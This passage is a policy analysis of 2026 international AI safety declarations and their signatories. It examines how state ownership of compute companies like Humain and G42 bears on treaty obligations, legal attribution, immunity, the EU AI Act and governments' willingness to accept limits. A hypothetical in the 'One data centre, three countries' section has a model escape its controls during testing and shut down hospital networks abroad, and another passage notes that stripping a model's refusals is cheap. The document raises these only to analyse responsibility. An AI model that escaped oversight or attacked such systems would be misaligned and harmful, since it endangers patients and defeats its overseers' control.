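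The clauses on incidents are weaker than the press coverage suggested. All sides commit in general terms to share information and give early warning. But on serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadline for reports, without agreeing on what counts as a reportable incident. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the Élysée's announcement included no implementation timetable or sanctions.

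The list of signatories grew quickly at first. The Prime Minister of Canada's page, last edited on 9 November, lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. By late the next morning, the Dutch government's page listed nine, after Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom joined. The Canadian page describes its list as open and "being updated", but it includes some signatories missing from the Dutch page, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

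Bahrain is the only Gulf monarchy on the list, and it also endorsed the September call. Because it has no compute company on the scale of Humain or G42, its signature is weak evidence of how state ownership affects a government's willingness to sign. The signature does show that the organisers of these texts were willing to include Gulf governments.

Two of the new signatories, Japan and Britain, soon indicated what they wanted from the declaration. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Libnanews reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intended to put AI at the forefront when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Seven of the nine governments in the table belong to the G20, all except the UAE and Qatar, so a text agreed there would cover far more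 owner states, but it would also need the consent of Russia, China and the United States.

### Refusals and missing invitations

A government may be missing from a list of signatories because it read the text and declined, because nobody asked it to sign, or because its officials had not finished reading. The list does not show which reason applies, though they imply very different things about whether the government accepts the agreement.

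The clearest refusals came from the United States and Britain, which attended the Paris summit in February 2025 but did not sign its declaration. Their reasons were nearly opposite. Vice-President J. D. Vance used his speech to warn against regulation that would hold back AI, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Britain first told Reuters that it would sign only what was in its national interest. Its spokespeople later said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

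The absence of the United States from the signatories in November 2026 looks like another refusal. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the participants, and every other government it lists signed. Later that month President Trump declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to the American public broadcaster VOA. The administration had accepted the New Delhi text in February, but its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight there too. He encouraged other countries to build their sovereign AI on American technology instead.

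China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement was also a choice, or at least not an oversight, because Chinese officials attended that day. Its absence in November 2026 is harder to interpret. ABC Color's list of participants includes no one from China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the UAE. Macron may not have invited them, or they may have declined. Since the declaration is open to new signatories, the lack of an invitation becomes a weaker explanation the longer they go without signing.

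For the UAE, objection to the contents seems the less likely explanation. It had endorsed the September call, which asks for more than the November declaration and which the declaration cites with approval. In the same days, it signed Macron's separate declaration on children. According to UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children*, Macron said its signatories had agreed that no AI system should reach children without prior testing, assessment and authorisation. A government that accepts prior authorisation for one group of users has no obvious objection in principle to voluntary evaluation for everyone. It may have practical reasons, such as waiting to see what Washington does. The UAE will also host the 2028 global AI summit, where it will have a large say in the text that others are asked to sign.

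Saudi Arabia's record is the hardest to explain. It has signed texts that name catastrophic risk, so it has not always objected to them. It has no confirmed signature on a text about frontier risk since it founded Humain in May 2025, and it has given no public reason. The September call was open to it from the start. President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch and encouraged others to join. France and Britain were also missing from that list, and both signed the November declaration seven weeks later, so a government's absence at a launch is weak evidence of its views.

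The rules of the Council of Europe convention keep most owner states out. European members and the states that helped negotiate the convention, including the United States, can sign. Other states can join only after it enters into force, and only if the Council invites them with the unanimous consent of the parties. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, China and India took no part in the negotiations, so they have not had the chance to sign or refuse. The Council expelled Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

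### The San Francisco Declaration

Six days after the Paris meeting, on 15 November 2026, the UAE and Qatar did sign a different kind of AI declaration, the San Francisco Declaration. It came from Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The other signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

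"Safety" in the Paris text means protecting people from what AI systems do, while the San Francisco text is about protecting the systems, and the supplies they need, from hostile governments and thieves. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) printed most of the San Francisco text, which treats economic security as part of national security and defines the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to guard. The signatories also reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their existing policies against "undue access, influence, or control". VOA (2026) reported that they would work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and that the infrastructure includes ports, energy and computer networks.

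The two aims overlap in places. Guarding a data centre well against spies makes a model's parameters harder to steal, which is also a safety goal. One of the signatories' five planned working groups will deal with security and resilience, and could take up more of this overlap. But a state-owned company could meet every aim in the San Francisco text and still train an untested model for its own government.

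Membership in Pax Silica is attractive to a government that depends on American chips. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reported that the UAE attended the first summit in December 2025 without signing. The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) did not include Saudi Arabia in its June list of members, and Saudi Arabia did not sign in San Francisco.

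Governments can sign both kinds of text. Britain and Japan signed the Paris and San Francisco declarations within a week, and Anews reported that the Netherlands, which signed the Paris declaration, was expected to join the San Francisco one soon. The UAE, Singapore and Australia signed both the San Francisco declaration and the September call. Qatar is the exception, with no confirmed signature on any safety text.

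China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to the San Francisco text, telling reporters that Beijing opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI and the division of countries along ideological lines. The objection serves China's interests, since the group was formed to reduce its members' dependence on China. It also raises a real difficulty for safety agreements, because limits on frontier models are much less useful if one of the two leading countries ignores them, whereas a supply-chain pact can work without a rival.

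### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two countries to communicate about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

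A duty to report incidents matters more than a telephone line. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but neither was obliged to use it in any particular case. A separate agreement in 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel between the United States and China is at best equivalent to the 1963 hotline. Nothing published so far obliges China to report that a model has escaped from a China Telecom data centre, or the United States to report the same about an American laboratory.

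In the week of the Paris meeting, Bessent said that the two governments would use the coming Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of AI safety problems and to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced systems. VOA, relaying Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism Bessent had discussed with Vice Premier He Lifeng in September was still not operational, and that senior officials were contacting each other directly instead. Direct contact can work when the officials trust each other and answer calls, but it depends on who holds the posts.

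Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed at the Shenzhen summit that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This would be broader than the understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put the 2024 understanding in writing at the time, but VOA found no mention of the new one in any written statement from the summit, so the evidence for it is one side's account of a conversation. VOA's report on the summit's results also gave no start date for the incident channel.

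For state-owned compute, the military understanding addresses defence, which the Paris statement of 2025 and the Council of Europe convention both exclude. The word "involved" is loose, though, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is still involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments defined which decisions must stay with people.

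### Whether texts gain signatories as they lose content

At first sight, agreements with specific measures seem to attract fewer governments. The Seoul ministers' statement, which included a plan for thresholds, was signed by 27 countries. The 2025 Paris statement dropped the thresholds and was signed by 58. The New Delhi text, which was entirely voluntary, had the support of 86 countries and two international organisations when India announced it, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) soon reported 89 countries and the EU. When specific measures returned later in 2026, the numbers fell to 20 for the September call and nine for the November declaration.

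The number of signatories depends partly on which governments were invited. The Bletchley text lists all 28 countries represented at the meeting, although it warns of catastrophic harm more bluntly than any summit declaration since. Nine of the ten governments that took part in Macron's November 2026 meeting signed a fairly demanding text. India's summit was open to far more countries, so its declaration was likely to have more signatories whatever its terms.

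The September call makes stronger demands than the November declaration, including mandatory testing and a possible international institution, yet more than twice as many countries signed it. This may be because its demands fall mostly on companies and the UN, and few of its signatories have a frontier developer at home. The November declaration, by contrast, contains commitments by the signatories themselves. This difference would also help explain why the UAE signed the call, since testing before deployment would fall mainly on tenants such as OpenAI, not on G42.

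Not all governments behave as the claim predicts. China does, as far as its record goes, having signed the general texts and stayed out of those with thresholds or outside evaluation. Britain did the opposite in Paris, where it refused the vaguer text and signed the more specific one. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden, but under Trump it refused even the mild statement of February 2025 before accepting New Delhi's.

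The number of countries that sign a text is a poor measure of how much AI it covers. Nolan put the American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at roughly 90%. The New Delhi declaration is the only one of these texts since Bletchley that both governments have accepted, and it places almost no obligations on them. The nine governments that signed the November declaration can control at most about a tenth of the world's AI compute. The declaration covers more than that because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it on their own behalf, although the US government did not.

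## Whether a government's signature binds the company it owns

Humain and G42 have not signed the November declaration themselves, so a safety agreement can reach them only through their governments, other countries' laws, or pledges they made elsewhere. Working through their governments is less effective than most people would expect, because a treaty binds the state that joins it, and international law generally treats a company as a separate legal person even when the state owns all of it.

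### When the company's act is the state's act

The law of attribution determines when a company's act counts as an act of the state. Lawyers usually start from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly rely on them. The Berne Union, the association of export-credit insurers, calls them an authoritative source in its briefing *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*.

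A state breaks international law only if an act is attributable to it and also breaches one of its international obligations. The AI summit declarations create no such obligation. If Humain trained an untested frontier model, Saudi Arabia would not be legally violating the Bletchley Declaration, even if the government had ordered the training. The rules on attribution would matter much more if governments agreed on a binding treaty.

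Article 4 covers the organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and the police. Anything an organ does in its official capacity, including business, is an act of the state. If a defence ministry ran a data centre and rented out the chips, the rental contract would be an act of the state. A government cannot avoid this rule by denying in its own law that a body is an organ. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which made the Falcon models, may well fall under Article 4 because it belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council. Humain probably does not, because it is a company with its own capital and customers.

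Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that hold some governmental power by law, such as a private security firm that guards prisoners. Such a body acts for the state only while it is using that power, and the state's share of its capital is not decisive. The International Law Commission gave the example of a railway company with police powers. The company acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets or buys rolling stock.

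Renting out chips looks like a commercial activity, similar to selling tickets. If Saudi law let Humain decide which other companies could open data centres, those decisions would be closer to a governmental function such as policing. The line between the two can differ by country because, according to the commentary, what people regard as "governmental" depends partly on a society's history and traditions.

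Under Article 8, a company's act is the state's if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Ownership gives a government the means to direct a company but does not prove that it did. The commentary cites rulings by the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which handled disputes arising from the 1979 revolution. In one case, a state-owned oil company had in effect seized property, but the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, the tribunal held Iran responsible because it found that the state had used its control of a company to achieve a particular result.

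Courts have disagreed about how much control makes a state responsible for a group's actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the United States was not responsible for everything done by the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels it financed, because it did not have "effective control" of the operations in question. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought "overall control" of an armed group could be enough. The ICJ kept to its stricter test in 2007.

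Under the stricter test, the crown prince's chairmanship of Humain and Amin's promise to accelerate if asked show influence, but they would not be enough to make a given training run an act of Saudi Arabia. A state order to train a particular model without testing it would be enough. Evidence of such an order would be in board minutes or a phone call, and foreign governments are unlikely to have access to either.

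This would let a government sign a treaty and leave the forbidden work to its company. International law disregards a company's separate legal status when the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. But that would be hard to prove of Humain, which has real customers and existed before any such treaty.

### The duty to prevent harm

A government can also be responsible for failing to stop what others do. In an example from the International Law Commission, private individuals seize an embassy. The seizure is not the host state's act, but the state is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. Lawyers call this kind of duty due diligence, and it requires the state to make a reasonable effort, not to guarantee a result.

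The same duty applies to harm that crosses borders. Fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged land in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s, and an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible although Canada did not own the plant. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it inferred that Albania must have known about them, and it had given no warning.

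State ownership alone proves little about whether a company's conduct is attributable to the state. It matters more to the question of knowledge, because a government with officials on the operator's board will find it harder to claim that it was unaware of what was happening in the facility. Such a government can also stop a tenant's work faster than one that has to go to court first, so a standard of reasonable effort should arguably require more of it.

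Even a non-binding declaration may help. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, agreed that advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, so they could not easily argue later that nobody had foreseen such harm.

States disagree, however, about whether due diligence is a legal duty when the harm travels through computer networks. France and the Netherlands have said it is, while Britain and Israel have doubted that customary law goes that far. There is also no settled view of what counts as reasonable effort for a government whose company hosts other people's AI models, though a safety agreement could define it.

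### Foreign courts

Suing the company itself avoids the question of attribution. The main obstacle is state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not judge another country's sovereign acts. It can protect state-owned companies, but most legal systems now make an exception for commercial activity. China adopted this exception in a law that took effect in January 2024.

In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 lets courts hear claims based on a foreign state's commercial activity in the country, or on commercial activity elsewhere that has a direct effect there. Judges decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at its nature rather than its purpose. Renting out chips is commercial even if the government's aim is national power, because any private company can do it. Immunity would probably hold if the same chips ran a model that broke into foreign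 networks for an intelligence service.

The PIF, Humain's majority owner, has lost an argument about this exception. In 2023 the PGA Tour demanded documents from the fund in a lawsuit over LIV Golf, the Saudi-backed league. A federal court in California decided that the fund's role in LIV was commercial and that immunity did not excuse it from handing over the documents. The parties ended the litigation before an appeals court ruled.

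Collecting on a judgment is harder than winning one. American law protects a foreign state's property from seizure unless the property is in the United States and in commercial use, and even then further conditions apply. Central bank reserves and military property have extra protection. The rules are looser for a state-owned company that does business in the United States, but a New York court still cannot seize chips in Riyadh. A creditor might be able to seize rent that an American client owed Humain, or assets that Humain held in New York after a listing there.

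The separation between company and state also limits what creditors can collect. Normally, someone who wins a case against Humain cannot take the kingdom's property, and the kingdom's creditors cannot take Humain's. American courts make exceptions when the state controls the company so closely that the company is merely its agent, or when respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice.

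State ownership is less of an obstacle in criminal cases. In 2019 American prosecutors charged Halkbank, a bank majority-owned by Turkey, with helping Iran evade sanctions by laundering billions of dollars. Halkbank claimed immunity as part of the Turkish state. In April 2023 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the 1976 Act covers only civil cases and so did not protect the bank. The two dissenters on that point would still have allowed the prosecution, under the commercial exception. The court left open whether older judge-made rules protected the bank, and in 2024 an appeals court held that they did not, because the alleged conduct was commercial.

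After Halkbank, an American prosecutor could charge a state-owned compute company with sanctions evasion or computer crime. The ruling does not directly make safety agreements enforceable, because breaking a declaration is not a crime. A country that wants its courts to enforce a safety rule against foreign companies must first write the rule into its own law.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union has written some of these rules into law in its AI Act, which applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whoever owns it. Publishing a free model for European users can count as placing it on the market. For AI systems, meaning products built on models, the Act also applies when the provider or user is abroad but the system's output is used in the EU.

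The Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Falcon 180B is well below that threshold, but the hypothetical training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed it. If Humain offered the resulting model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the parameters from theft and report serious incidents. It would also need a representative in the EU.

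The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company that only rents out chips has none of these duties, because it is not the provider of its tenant's model. A company that runs someone else's open model does not necessarily have them either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's refusals.

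The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If an army's planning system is later sold to hospitals, the Act applies to the civilian use. But a government's most dangerous model could easily be one built for its military and never offered in Europe. If Humain trained such a model for the Saudi armed forces, either its military use or its absence from the European market would be enough to put it outside the Act.

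In September 2012 the European Commission opened a competition case against Gazprom, the Russian state-controlled gas company. A week later President Putin signed a decree requiring strategic companies to get government permission before giving information to foreign authorities. Gazprom nevertheless accepted binding commitments in 2018, because it wanted to keep selling gas in Europe. A compute company whose customers are mostly in the Gulf, Asia and America would have less to lose by refusing.

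### What the companies promised themselves

Two state-linked companies made safety promises before any law required them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them G42 and TII. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, each company undertook to:

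- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment;
- set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds;
- publish a safety framework explaining all this before the Paris summit of February 2025.

The commitments are voluntary and cover only frontier models and systems. One clause usefully links them to governments by saying that a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which its home government is party. If the UAE joined a treaty that set thresholds, G42 and TII would already have said that theirs should match. Another clause says that details too sensitive to publish should go to trusted parties such as the home government. This clause is weaker for a state-owned company than for a private one because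 the home government is also the owner.

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before the deadline, with help from SaferAI and METR, two organisations that study AI risk. Its thresholds cover biological threats and offensive cyberattacks. G42's summary mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as potential future additions, so the published framework has no threshold for loss of control. When a model crosses a threshold, G42 is supposed to move up through four levels of protection against misuse and four against theft.

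A governance board of company officers, including the general counsel and the chief responsible AI officer, oversees this. G42 also promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report. On an annual schedule, the first external review would have been due by about February 2026.

On paper, G42's framework compares well with those of other companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and above the median of 18%. It got the highest score of any company, 90%, for describing how securely it would store models at each level of capability. The researchers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. They also graded only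 the documents, so a company could score well without following its framework.

State ownership does not seem to explain the weaknesses, since private companies have them too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the frameworks of leading American developers had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

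TII has shown less progress. A December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the signatories that had not published a framework. When TII signed, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called it a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and said it would make its models open-source, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024). Those aims can conflict, because a developer cannot withdraw a published model if tests later reveal a danger.

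Humain did not exist when the companies signed in Seoul. It could have joined later, as four others did, but as of December 2025 METR did not list it as a signatory, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) did not include it among the twelve companies with published policies. There is no clear evidence that it has published an equivalent since. Humain may still have internal rules, but outsiders have no known published commitment to hold it to.

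Some laws now make such promises enforceable. Under California's SB-53, as Stelling and colleagues point out, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates that framework. The law covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and no Gulf company is known to have trained a model that large. G42's promises also do not cover its tenants, so when OpenAI trains or runs a model at Stargate UAE, OpenAI's framework applies instead of G42's.

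### One data centre, three countries

Suppose a state-owned operator in country A rents 20,000 chips to a private developer from country B. During testing, the developer's model escapes its controls, breaks into hospital networks in country C and shuts them down. Nobody in A's government ordered the work. Which duties apply depends on which agreements A has signed.

| | A has signed nothing | A has joined a treaty on states' own models | A has joined a treaty on operators "regardless of ownership" |
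|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Reasonable effort to stop harm it knows about | The same, plus testing the models it develops itself | The same, plus regulating every operator in the country |
| Operator | Its contract and the ordinary law of A | The same | Also A's new rules, such as checking tenants and stopping untested models |
| State B | Its existing treaties and any duty to prevent harm from its own territory | The same | The same, unless B joins too |
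| Developer | The law of B and C, and its own pledges | The same | Also the conditions that A makes operators impose |

Even if A has signed nothing, C can still complain that A failed to exercise due diligence. The complaint is strong if C telephoned on the first day and A let the model run for another week, but weak if the whole attack took an hour. Hospitals in C could also sue the operator in their own courts, though the developer is the more obvious defendant. Immunity should not be a problem because renting out chips is a commercial activity, but the hospitals would have to show that the operator was at fault. An operator that never asked what its tenant was doing may be in a better position than one that asked and carried on.

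A's signature changes little if the treaty covers only models that states develop themselves. The model belongs to a company from B, and the operator's decision to rent out the chips is not A's act, so A could comply fully with the treaty and the hospitals would still lose their networks. If A had signed only a political declaration, it would have no new legal duty, though C could cite the text as evidence that A knew about the danger.

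Because treaties normally bind states rather than companies, a clause covering operators "regardless of ownership" would oblige A to pass rules for every large data centre on its territory and to supervise them. C would no longer have to prove that A controlled the company, because failing to regulate it would be A's own breach. A would break the treaty as soon as it exempted the company, even if no model had escaped.

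If a treaty requires parties to "ensure" that operators follow the rules, courts may read this as a duty to make reasonable efforts, as an international tribunal did in 2011 for states that sponsor seabed mining. A state that wrote good rules and enforced them would then not automatically be responsible when an operator broke them.

Governments can accept more responsibility than this. The International Law Commission allowed for special undertakings that make a state responsible for people it would not otherwise answer for. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states took responsibility for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Under a similar clause for compute, A would answer for its operator's breaches even if it had tried to prevent them.

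The drafters would also have to say who the operator is, since at Oxagon it could be either DataVolt or Nebius. A clause limited to each party's territory would make France responsible for supervising the MGX campus near Paris. The UAE would have no duty there unless the treaty also covered a government's companies abroad.

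## Whether owning the company makes a government less willing to accept limits

Even a treaty that covered every operator, state-owned or private, would need the states that own compute companies to join. People commonly give four reasons to expect these states to refuse. An owner loses income and prestige when it restrains its company. Governments are lenient with the bodies they own. Each extra national project adds a competitor, and competitors cut corners on safety. Finally, a country that relies on foreign models can suddenly lose access to them, which makes its government reluctant to slow down a company of its own.

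All four are partly true, but they don't all lead to the same conclusion. A government that expects to enforce the limits leniently on its own company might sign an agreement more readily, because it doesn't expect to be restricted much.

### Lost income and prestige

Suppose a safety limit cuts a compute company's yearly profit by $100 million. If the company is private and pays tax at 20%, its government loses $20 million. If the government owns about 98.5% of the company, as the Saudi state does with Humain, it loses nearly all of the $100 million.

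For now, the rent at stake is small for a rich state. Humain plans to rent perhaps 15,000 chips to an American client. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, they would bring in about $260 million a year if they were never idle. The Saudi government spends around $350 billion a year. A limit on training would cost Humain only part of that rent, because the client could still run finished models on the same chips. But if Humain reaches its 2030 target of 3 GW, it will have about 900,000 chips, which would bring in nearly $16 billion a year at the same price.

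Prestige is harder to measure. The Saudi crown prince chairs Humain, so halting it would mean halting his own project, whereas a government can distance itself from a private company that has to stop. But leaders can also gain prestige by signing agreements. The UAE will host the 2028 AI summit and presumably wants it to produce results.

Ownership also has a safety advantage, because an owner can stop its company much faster than a legislature can stop someone else's. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The crown prince could probably halt a training run at Humain with a phone call. Tareq Amin, who promised to accelerate if asked, would presumably also agree to slow down, and Humain has very few private shareholders who might object. Contracts would limit this control somewhat. A tenant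 that had paid for its chips could claim damages, and at Stargate UAE, G42 would have to persuade OpenAI and Oracle to stop or cut off the electricity.

But being able to order restraint easily doesn't give a government a reason to want it. A private order also does little to reassure other governments, because a chairman can give and withdraw it without their knowing. A law is more reassuring because it is public and repealing it takes another law.

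Governments that own no compute company can be just as unwilling to accept limits. The United States owns no large commercial operator, yet it refused to sign even the mild Paris statement of February 2025, while the UAE endorsed a call for mandatory testing. American developers bring their country tax revenue, jobs and military advantages, which a government will want to protect whoever owns the companies. State ownership probably makes a government more reluctant, but not by enough to predict which governments will sign.

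### Leniency towards public bodies

The best evidence on leniency comes from American environmental law, which applies the same rules to public and private facilities. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) used official records to study 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. It also covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

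The statistical models adjusted for each facility's size and past violations, local poverty and unemployment, the state and the year. Without these adjustments, the comparison could mislead, since public hospitals may be older or serve poorer areas. In the table, a "significant" difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Significant? |
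|---|---|---|
| Breaking Clean Air Act rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

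The evidence that public bodies break the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators let them off. Some of the differences in compliance are small in absolute terms. Just over 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance, so "9% more likely" means about one extra percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large polluter to the clean-air data, the differences were no longer significant, which they attributed to how varied the facilities were.

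Teodoro and Konisky (2015) explained in *Environmental Regulation*, a short summary for policymakers, why the usual penalties work badly on public bodies. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, but the manager of a public plant needs politicians to approve the spending. Regulators also can't credibly threaten to close a body that provides an essential service. The researchers gave the example of the US Navy, which the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down.

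Public bodies can also ask politicians for help. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company that the US government owns, lost a series of court cases over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam. Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

In a 2008 study of American water systems, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded instead that, other things being equal, public and private systems differed little in compliance. Konisky and Teodoro replied that the 2008 results did contain several differences and, allowing for the methods, broadly agreed with their own. Serious breaches were uncommon in either case, and utilities in the later study averaged 0.15 health violations a year, or about one every seven years.

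People also worry that private owners will neglect safety to save money. American nuclear power offers a test. From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers (Davis and Wolfram 2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). The new owners sold electricity at market prices, so they earned more when the reactors ran for longer. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares how safety changed at these reactors and at the ones utilities kept. It covers fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation, and unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction.

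Safety at the sold reactors improved, if anything, although safety incidents are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The sales probably didn't make the reactors less safe, but it's doubtful that they improved safety much.

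These sales are only indirect evidence about state ownership, because the sellers were investor-owned utilities whose prices regulators controlled (*Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, 2019). Hausman's explanation for the improvement is more useful. In an article for the London School of Economics (2014), she suggested that the new owners took more care because a long shutdown would cost them a lot of profit, but stressed that this depended on a strong regulator able to close unsafe plants. A compute company whose chairman also runs the government has much less reason to fear closure.

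Data centres, like power plants, are expensive sites that run day and night and lose money when they stop. But water inspectors can compare a sample with a legal limit, and AI models have no comparable limits. Local governments also owned most of the public plants in the American studies, including 87% of the public power plants, and state and federal agencies regulated them. Humain's regulator and owner belong to the same government, which is likely to make leniency worse. Konisky and Teodoro found more violations at federal facilities too, which are the closest match in their data.

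The harm would also fall on different people. Dirty water makes local people ill, and they can complain or vote, whereas a dangerous model running in Riyadh might do most of its damage abroad. On the other hand, Humain has rich owners and can afford safety staff that a small-town water utility can't. The American figures make it plausible that governments are lenient with their own compute companies, but we can't use them to estimate how lenient.

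Leniency toward its own company mainly makes a government's promise less reliable. A government that expects to overlook the company's breaches gives up little by signing an agreement, so it might sign willingly. It could make the promise more believable by putting the regulator under a different ministry from the one that owns the company or, better, by letting people outside the government check compliance. Its willingness to accept outside checks is therefore better evidence of its intentions than its signing the agreement.

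### Whether more projects mean more racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which luck decides and which can be anything from 0 to a maximum, *μ*. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

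c − s

The teams' choices also depend on how hostile they are to one another. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of hostility. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose teams A and B know each other's capability, A is ahead by 0.3, and their hostility is 0.6. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B can win by choosing a level just below 0.5. That gives B almost a 50% chance of a safe win, with an expected value of about 0.5. If B lets A win, there is an 80% chance of an outcome that B values at 0.4, for an expected value of 0.32, so B chooses the lower safety level and wins.

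To prevent this, A has to lower its own safety level to 0.5. B would then need to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth about 0.2, and letting A win is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. B no longer gains by undercutting A. A wins the race, but with a 50% risk of disaster. In general, the highest safety level that A can keep without B undercutting it is

s = A's lead ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead were only 0.1, the risk of disaster would be about 83%. If its lead were 0.6 or more, A could afford to be completely safe. It could also be completely safe with a lead of 0.3 if hostility fell to 0.3.

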